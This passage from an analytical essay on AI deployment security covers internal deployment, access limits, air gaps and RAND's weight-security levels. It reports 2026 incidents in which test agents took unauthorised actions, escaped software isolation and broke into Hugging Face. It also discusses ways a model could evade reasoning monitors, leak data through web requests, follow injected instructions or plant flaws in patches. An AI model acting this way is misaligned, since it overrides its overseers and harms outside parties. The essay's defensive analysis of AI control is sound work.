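Several people had argued before 2026 that a model can be dangerous before its release. Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that a rule to stop development at the critical level lets a developer build a critical model first, which he called "a dangerous thing to have around at all". He wanted development to stop when there was only a risk of crossing the threshold, so that no company would train a system with critical cyber capability or keep one for internal use.

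METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) made the broader argument that, before a model is released, thieves could copy it from the developer's servers, employees could misuse it, or it could act against the developer's wishes. Tests run just before release come too late for all three. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier and to tell outsiders more about unreleased models.

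In April 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, examined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever sells the model. Apollo expected companies to have strong reasons to give their best models to their own researchers first. A company could then automate much of its AI research while outsiders knew little about it, and a model with harmful aims would be close to the systems that train its successors. Apollo also warned that a company could gain enormous power unnoticed. It recommended that safety frameworks cover internal use and that companies share information about that use with governments.

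The incidents of 2026 confirm part of this. An unreleased model caused serious harm to another company, and tests before release could not have prevented it because the harm happened during those tests. The incidents are weaker evidence for Apollo's main scenario, since the agents were pursuing test scores and nobody has reported that they tried to influence how OpenAI trains its models. But the agents did reach a research cluster, which brought them closer to that scenario than OpenAI had intended.

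OpenAI's rules only partly covered this stage. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whatever the company plans to do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level. The research model behind the break-in was of comparable scale, so it may not have triggered the requirement either. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among its research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests.

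The position changed with Astra. In September, OpenAI said that unauthorised actions by the model and misuse by malicious people could each cause severe harm, and that it had to guard against both during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the model lists stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model's parameters among the steps the company took to secure its own use.

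### What a small group still gains

Limiting access reduces autonomy risk in one way, because fewer users usually run fewer copies of a model. The formula for misuse also applies here, with runs replacing users and unrequested actions replacing misuse. At the 5.51% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the chance of at least one such action passes 50% after 13 runs. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.07%, that takes about 1,000 runs. It would take longer in ordinary work, because every run in OpenAI's test included an opportunity to exploit a forbidden service, and doing so does not always cause harm.

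A thousand runs is not many for one organisation. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages during the July incident, all belonging to a single user, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A developer that cuts its customers from 10,000 to 100 reduces the number of runs a hundredfold only if the remaining customers use the model no more than the average customer did, and a security company or research laboratory probably uses it much more. Limiting the number of agents would address the risk more directly than limiting the number of customers. The formula also holds only if runs are independent, but the agents in July shared their discoveries, so hundreds could use a way out that one of them found.

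Trusted users may also work with fewer safeguards. OpenAI had not given its test agents the protections of its public products. When it later repeated the hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If a developer restricted access enough to cut the number of runs by a factor of 100, but gave the remaining users a version without those protections, the expected number of incidents would stay about the same. Testers sometimes have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, and vetted customers sometimes need fewer refusals, but neither group needs a model that is free to act outside its task. Developers can relax the safeguards against misuse for these users and keep the ones against unauthorised action.

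A stronger argument for limiting a model to a small group is that a company can watch a few thousand runs on its own computers more carefully than millions of conversations with the public. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

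OpenAI, the most trusted user of its own models, supervised its agents badly. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand their significance. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm. Restricting a model to a few users does not guarantee that anyone is supervising it, and it leaves fewer outsiders who could notice a problem.

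How well supervision works also depends on how the model behaves. The July agents were easy to understand afterwards because they wrote down what they were doing, often in plain language, and labelled some actions as unauthorised. The same software would have much less to find if a model left its aims out of its written reasoning. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a monitor would be even harder to catch.

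Shutdown has similar limits. OpenAI could stop its test runs without asking any customer, and under its new rules staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have saved days in July. A pause works if the model is still running where the developer can reach it, and if the harm builds up slowly enough that stopping within half an hour still limits it. Stopping a run does not recover stolen data or withdraw an email, which is why AISI needed GitHub's help after its own incident.

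Limiting access to a small group therefore helps most when the model rarely oversteps and does not hide it when it does, because fewer runs then mean proportionally fewer incidents, and staff have a fair chance of stopping each one early. The benefit shrinks as the model gets better at concealment or causes damage faster, and checking users' identities does not tell a developer which kind of model it has.

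The other options are to change the model or to limit what it can reach. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it an open question whether such training reliably gives a model sound goals. The Forum uses "access control" to mean both checks on users and limits on the systems a model can connect to, but only the limits restrain a model that is already misbehaving. According to The Insider, OpenAI resumed training in October after its September pause, with stronger safeguards and its models cut off from the internet.

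## Air-gapped systems and very narrow access

A model that is "cut off from the internet" may run on a connected server behind a filter, or on a computer in a locked room with no cable leading out. Mowshowitz's exception for very narrow groups called for something close to the locked room. The US standards body NIST lists a definition of an air gap in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand. Josefowitz's *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022) quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly", which would also rule out radio links. NIST's *Glossary* collects such entries from NIST publications and warns readers not to treat them as official.

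By this definition, an air gap separates two particular systems. A network of a thousand computers can be air-gapped from the internet while its computers are all connected to each other. Judging what isolation achieves requires knowing which systems the gap separates and what remains connected on the model's side.

| Degree of isolation | What remains connected | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
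| Approved networks | The model is online but accepts requests only from listed addresses | Use of stolen credentials from elsewhere | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Software isolation | The machines, with filters that block most traffic | Most traffic, as long as the filters work | OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 |
| Private network | Many computers, sometimes at several sites, but not the internet | Attacks and leaks over the internet | Microsoft's service for US intelligence agencies |
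| Full disconnection | One machine or one room | All network traffic, so that only people and storage media cross | A computer in a locked laboratory |

A single wrong setting or filter flaw can break software isolation, as the July incidents showed. A private network has no internet-facing filter for a model to get past, but the model can still reach anything else on that network.

### Four deployments for governments

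In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the cloud had no internet connection and ran on a network that only the US government could reach. Microsoft spent 18 months building the service, including overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, which by numbers alone is too many to be the very narrow group Mowshowitz had in mind.

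OpenAI's models reached Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the following year. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install them on Venado, a supercomputer it runs with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips, and move the machine to a classified network. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. OpenAI worked with Microsoft on the installation, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. In May, an OpenAI representative brought the parameters of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the model was running on the classified network by late August. A member of staff told Vox that demand was "immediately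 overwhelming", so isolation did not keep the model's use small.

Google sells both air-gapped and connected versions of its on-site cloud product. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the air-gapped version as running entirely inside the customer's perimeter, with no link to the internet or to Google's own cloud. The connected version also puts hardware on the customer's site, but Google manages it over a link to its cloud, so on-site hardware is not necessarily isolated. *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* calls one form of the product an "air-gapped cloud", meaning a private network of many machines. A smaller air-gapped appliance received clearance for the US Defense Department's Secret data in May 2025, according to Palmer (2025). Google offers its Gemini models on the air-gapped product, and early users of on-premises Gemini included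 three Singapore government bodies, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

Anthropic's case is the least public. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing a New York Times report, describes a contract in preparation for Anthropic to supply models for the classified networks of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. The NSA would run Anthropic's Mythos model on its own older chips. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, so Mythos was reportedly the only short-term option.

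Isolation protects the rest of the world from a model that exceeds its instructions, but it does not protect the facility where the model runs. A US official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. Even the official's more cautious account suggests that a model on a classified network would find weaknesses in the computers around it. At Los Alamos, those computers hold some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear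 weapons, and the model installed there has had access to that data since August 2025, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026).

### Three reasons to isolate a model

Isolation can protect a model's parameters from theft, stop the model from reaching outside systems, or keep users' data from the developer. An arrangement that achieves one of these goals may do little for the others.

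The government deployments were mainly meant to protect data. Spy agencies wanted to use a language model on secret files without the contents leaking or being stolen by hackers. Microsoft therefore made its model static, meaning it reads files but does not learn from them, so a secret in one analyst's question cannot become part of the model and reappear in an answer to someone else.

Installing a model at a customer's site creates another copy to guard against theft. Los Alamos can probably guard a copy as well as OpenAI can, but a developer that sells air-gapped systems to many customers depends on the one with the weakest security. One remedy is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data and parameters encrypted except while it is working on them, so that the machine's owner cannot read them. Nvidia promotes this feature for Gemini on Google's hardware. But Thiergart, Tzfati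 and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that vendors do not claim their commercial designs withstand physical attacks. A customer with the machine on its own site has every opportunity to carry out such an attack.

Autonomy risk depends on whether the model can reach outside systems, and none of the four deployments was announced with the aim of preventing that. A private network partly prevents it. It would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but not out of OpenAI's own research cluster if the cluster had been on the same network.

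### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard reference on protecting a model's parameters, or weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
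|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
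| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed on the lower security levels but much less on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

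RAND's isolation rule for SL5 exempts models in production use, meaning those that serve users. RAND wanted more research into hardware that would let a developer serve a model at that level of security. A model that customers reach over the internet therefore could not have the isolation that RAND prescribes for stored weights, even if it has only a few customers.

Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for reaching SL5, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 protections in place within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, because such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to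 it. That would remove much of the commercial objection to isolation.

The design is a private network with no outside connection, although it may link several sites, including offices, over encrypted lines. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times. A physical limit on outgoing data prevents a thief who has defeated every other protection from copying the weights quickly. Staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted storage media.

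This limit is most effective when few people use the model. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and the line out of the enclave carries 400 bytes of text per second for each user, which is much faster than anyone reads. A thief who took over the whole line would need about 32 years to copy the weights if the line were sized for five users, about six days if it were sized for 10,000 (the number Microsoft's service could theoretically have), and less than an hour and a half if it were sized for a million simultaneous users. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work, and both views may be right for services of different sizes.

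The draft leaves large questions open, including whether encrypted lines between distant sites can withstand a leading state's attacks and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current practice also falls far short of the draft. One of the standard's authors said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops. Isolating the weights also does not protect the know-how behind them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some of that know-how can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

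*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide what SL5 requires, including secure sites and counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay, because each further layer of security costs much more than the last and most of the benefit goes to society. The economic argument is sound, but a government that provides the buildings and clears the staff also gains considerable control over who uses the model, the danger raised by the US approvals of June 2026. RAND noted that developers find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil.

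### What the developer loses

A developer that installs its model on a customer's isolated network loses most of the control it would have if it hosted the model itself. The logs stay with the customer unless the developer has security-cleared staff on site. Someone has to carry each new classifier in and install it. To revoke access, the developer must either persuade the customer to delete its copy or send someone to collect it.

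Anthropic could not have remotely switched off a copy of its model in a disconnected building when the US directive arrived in June 2026. A foreign government might consider this a good reason to buy such a copy, because the US government could not turn the model off overnight, though it could still block updates and replacement parts. But being unable to switch off a copy remotely is a serious problem for a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model.

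Losing the logs can cancel out the benefit of better protection from theft. In the invented programme with 2,000 vetted users, misuse by users contributes 0.2% to the yearly risk and leaks contribute 0.5%, for a total of 0.7%. Suppose isolation cuts the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, so that leaks contribute only 0.1%. If the developer's monitoring had been stopping half of all misuse by users, losing it raises the risk from misuse to 0.4%, and the total still falls to 0.5%. If monitoring had been stopping 80%, losing it raises the risk from misuse to 1% and the total to 1.1%, which is worse than before. These figures apply only if nobody replaces the developer's monitoring. A government can watch its own staff closely, and probably better than a company could, but its monitoring doesn't protect against misuse that is official policy.

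Isolated users also tend to get older models. GPT-4 had been public for more than a year when Microsoft's isolated version went live. An isolated network can also run only the models its chips can support, as the NSA found. The White House approved $9 billion for new AI chips to relieve the shortage of chips, subject to Congress's approval, according to The Decoder.

Another drawback of very narrow access is that it can hide what a model is capable of. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do the way the internet will once the model is public. A developer that lets only a few people use a model may therefore underestimate it without realizing it. This does limited harm while the model is confined to one room, but it becomes dangerous if the developer later cites years of uneventful use there as evidence that the model is safe to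 release.

### Contracts where monitoring is impossible

When a developer cannot see how a customer uses its model, it has to rely more on the contract to limit that use. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department arose partly because the department wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The NSA contract reportedly omits that phrase and forbids the agency from processing Americans' data with the model. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement, and the White House wanted to use it as a template for deals with other companies.

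On paper, Anthropic therefore kept a restriction it had failed to get from the Pentagon, but it is much less clear how it would learn of a breach. Anthropic could check requests on its own servers for signs of surveillance, but on the NSA's network it would depend on the agency's internal oversight, the courts or a whistleblower. Anthropic's bargaining position may also have been temporary. The agency needed a model that ran on older chips, and new hardware would let it choose among suppliers that might accept broader terms.

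At Los Alamos, OpenAI researchers with security clearance were to provide "careful and selective review of use cases", according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Unlike a contract clause, this review lets OpenAI ask what a project is for and object before it starts. But approving projects does not show reviewers what people type, and a selective review will miss some projects. A stronger arrangement would give a few cleared employees of the developer the right to sample logs on the isolated network and report breaches to an official outside the agency that uses the model.

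### People and storage media still cross the gap

Every useful isolated system needs data from outside, and people bring it in. Computer Hope's *Air gap* explains that the malware Stuxnet infected an air-gapped system through a USB stick. Disabling the drives and ports would make such an infection very hard, but it would also block the updates and files that the work requires. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes removable media as the normal way to move data across the gap, so most isolated systems keep open the route Stuxnet took.

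An AI model gives attackers a way into an isolated system without a malicious program, because it may follow instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a comment in a source code file. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a physically separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

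Information leaving an air-gapped system is harder to check than information entering it, because people can carry it out in their memory. Supervision at the door can stop the theft of two terabytes of weights, which nobody can memorise, but a person can easily remember a short exploit or the missing step in a recipe for a poison.

### Five engineers and a copied code base

A developer might have a model rated high in all four of OpenAI's 2023 categories and want to use it only to find and repair flaws in the software that runs hospital equipment. It could put the model on a single machine in a guarded room, with no network connection or wireless hardware, and allow only five named engineers to use it, two of whom must always be present.

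A technician outside copies the source code, the tools for building it and a set of tests onto new storage media. Another group screens the files, and an engineer carries them in. The model searches the copy for flaws and tries its exploits on a test version of the software on the same machine. It proposes a patch for each real flaw, and an engineer writes a short description of the problem in their own words. Only the patch and that description leave the room, while the conversations, the exploits and the used storage media stay inside. Two reviewers who have never talked to the model check every changed line, rebuild the software on a separate computer and run the tests.

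| Risk | What this arrangement removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks on outside systems from the room, use by anyone with a stolen password | An engineer who remembers an exploit, attackers who work out the flaw from the patch |
| CBRN | Questions from anyone except the five | An engineer who asks for a recipe and memorises it |
| Persuasion | Messages to the public | Influence on the engineers, and through them on their managers |
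| Autonomy | Direct action on any outside system | Sabotage of the patches, the tests or the logs in the room |

Most of the reduction in CBRN risk comes from giving fewer people access. Cutting the group from 2,000 to five cuts the chance of misuse by a factor of 400 if the engineers are no more malicious than the average member of the larger group. The air gap contributes little, since a person can memorize a recipe. The developer should therefore leave the model's refusals and classifiers on biology and chemistry switched on, because the engineers don't need help with pathogens to repair hospital software. The second engineer in the room is a further check, as long as both can read the whole conversation.

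The arrangement limits the model's audience to five people, and the reviewers judge each patch without reading the model's argument for it. These measures should be enough to protect against a moderately persuasive model.

The patches are the weakest point. They are the only model output meant to leave the room, and hospitals will install them on thousands of devices. If the model inserted a subtle flaw, the engineers would carry the attack across the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the model's patches contain a planted flaw and that a reviewer catches 90% of them. Over 500 patches, the chance that at least one planted flaw gets through is about 39%. With two such reviewers who make independent mistakes, it falls to about 5%. Two people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true figure would lie somewhere between. Requiring short patches would help, as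 would having a person write the repair from the model's description of the original flaw, though this would be slower.

This project would still be much safer than giving the same model to five engineers over the internet. It would also be slow, but the delay would matter little. The volunteers who maintain open-source software already had more reports from Glasswing than they could handle, so the model's speed may not limit the number of repairs.

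### Work that needs a connection

Finding flaws, checking a mathematical proof and analysing a fixed set of medical records all suit an isolated room because the whole problem can be copied into it. Some work that normally uses the internet could also be done there with preparation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave its agents live internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools. It could instead have copied a collection of tools onto the test network beforehand, though the test would have been less realistic.

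An assistant that browses the web cannot work on an air-gapped system. Each page it opens depends on what it found on the last one, so nobody can copy the right pages in advance. If a person fetched them by hand at five minutes a page, a task that needs 200 pages would take almost 17 hours. Read-only web access could still leak data, because a computer has to send a request to read a page, and a model could hide data in the address it requests. On some websites, opening a link also triggers an action, such as confirming an order.

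A model that talks to the public is also hard to isolate, because its users cannot come into the room. Staff might be able to print the public's questions, carry them in and carry the answers out after review, which could work for a few dozen important questions a day. At a million questions a day, with two minutes of review for each answer, this would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts, all reading the output of a model that might be too persuasive to read safely.
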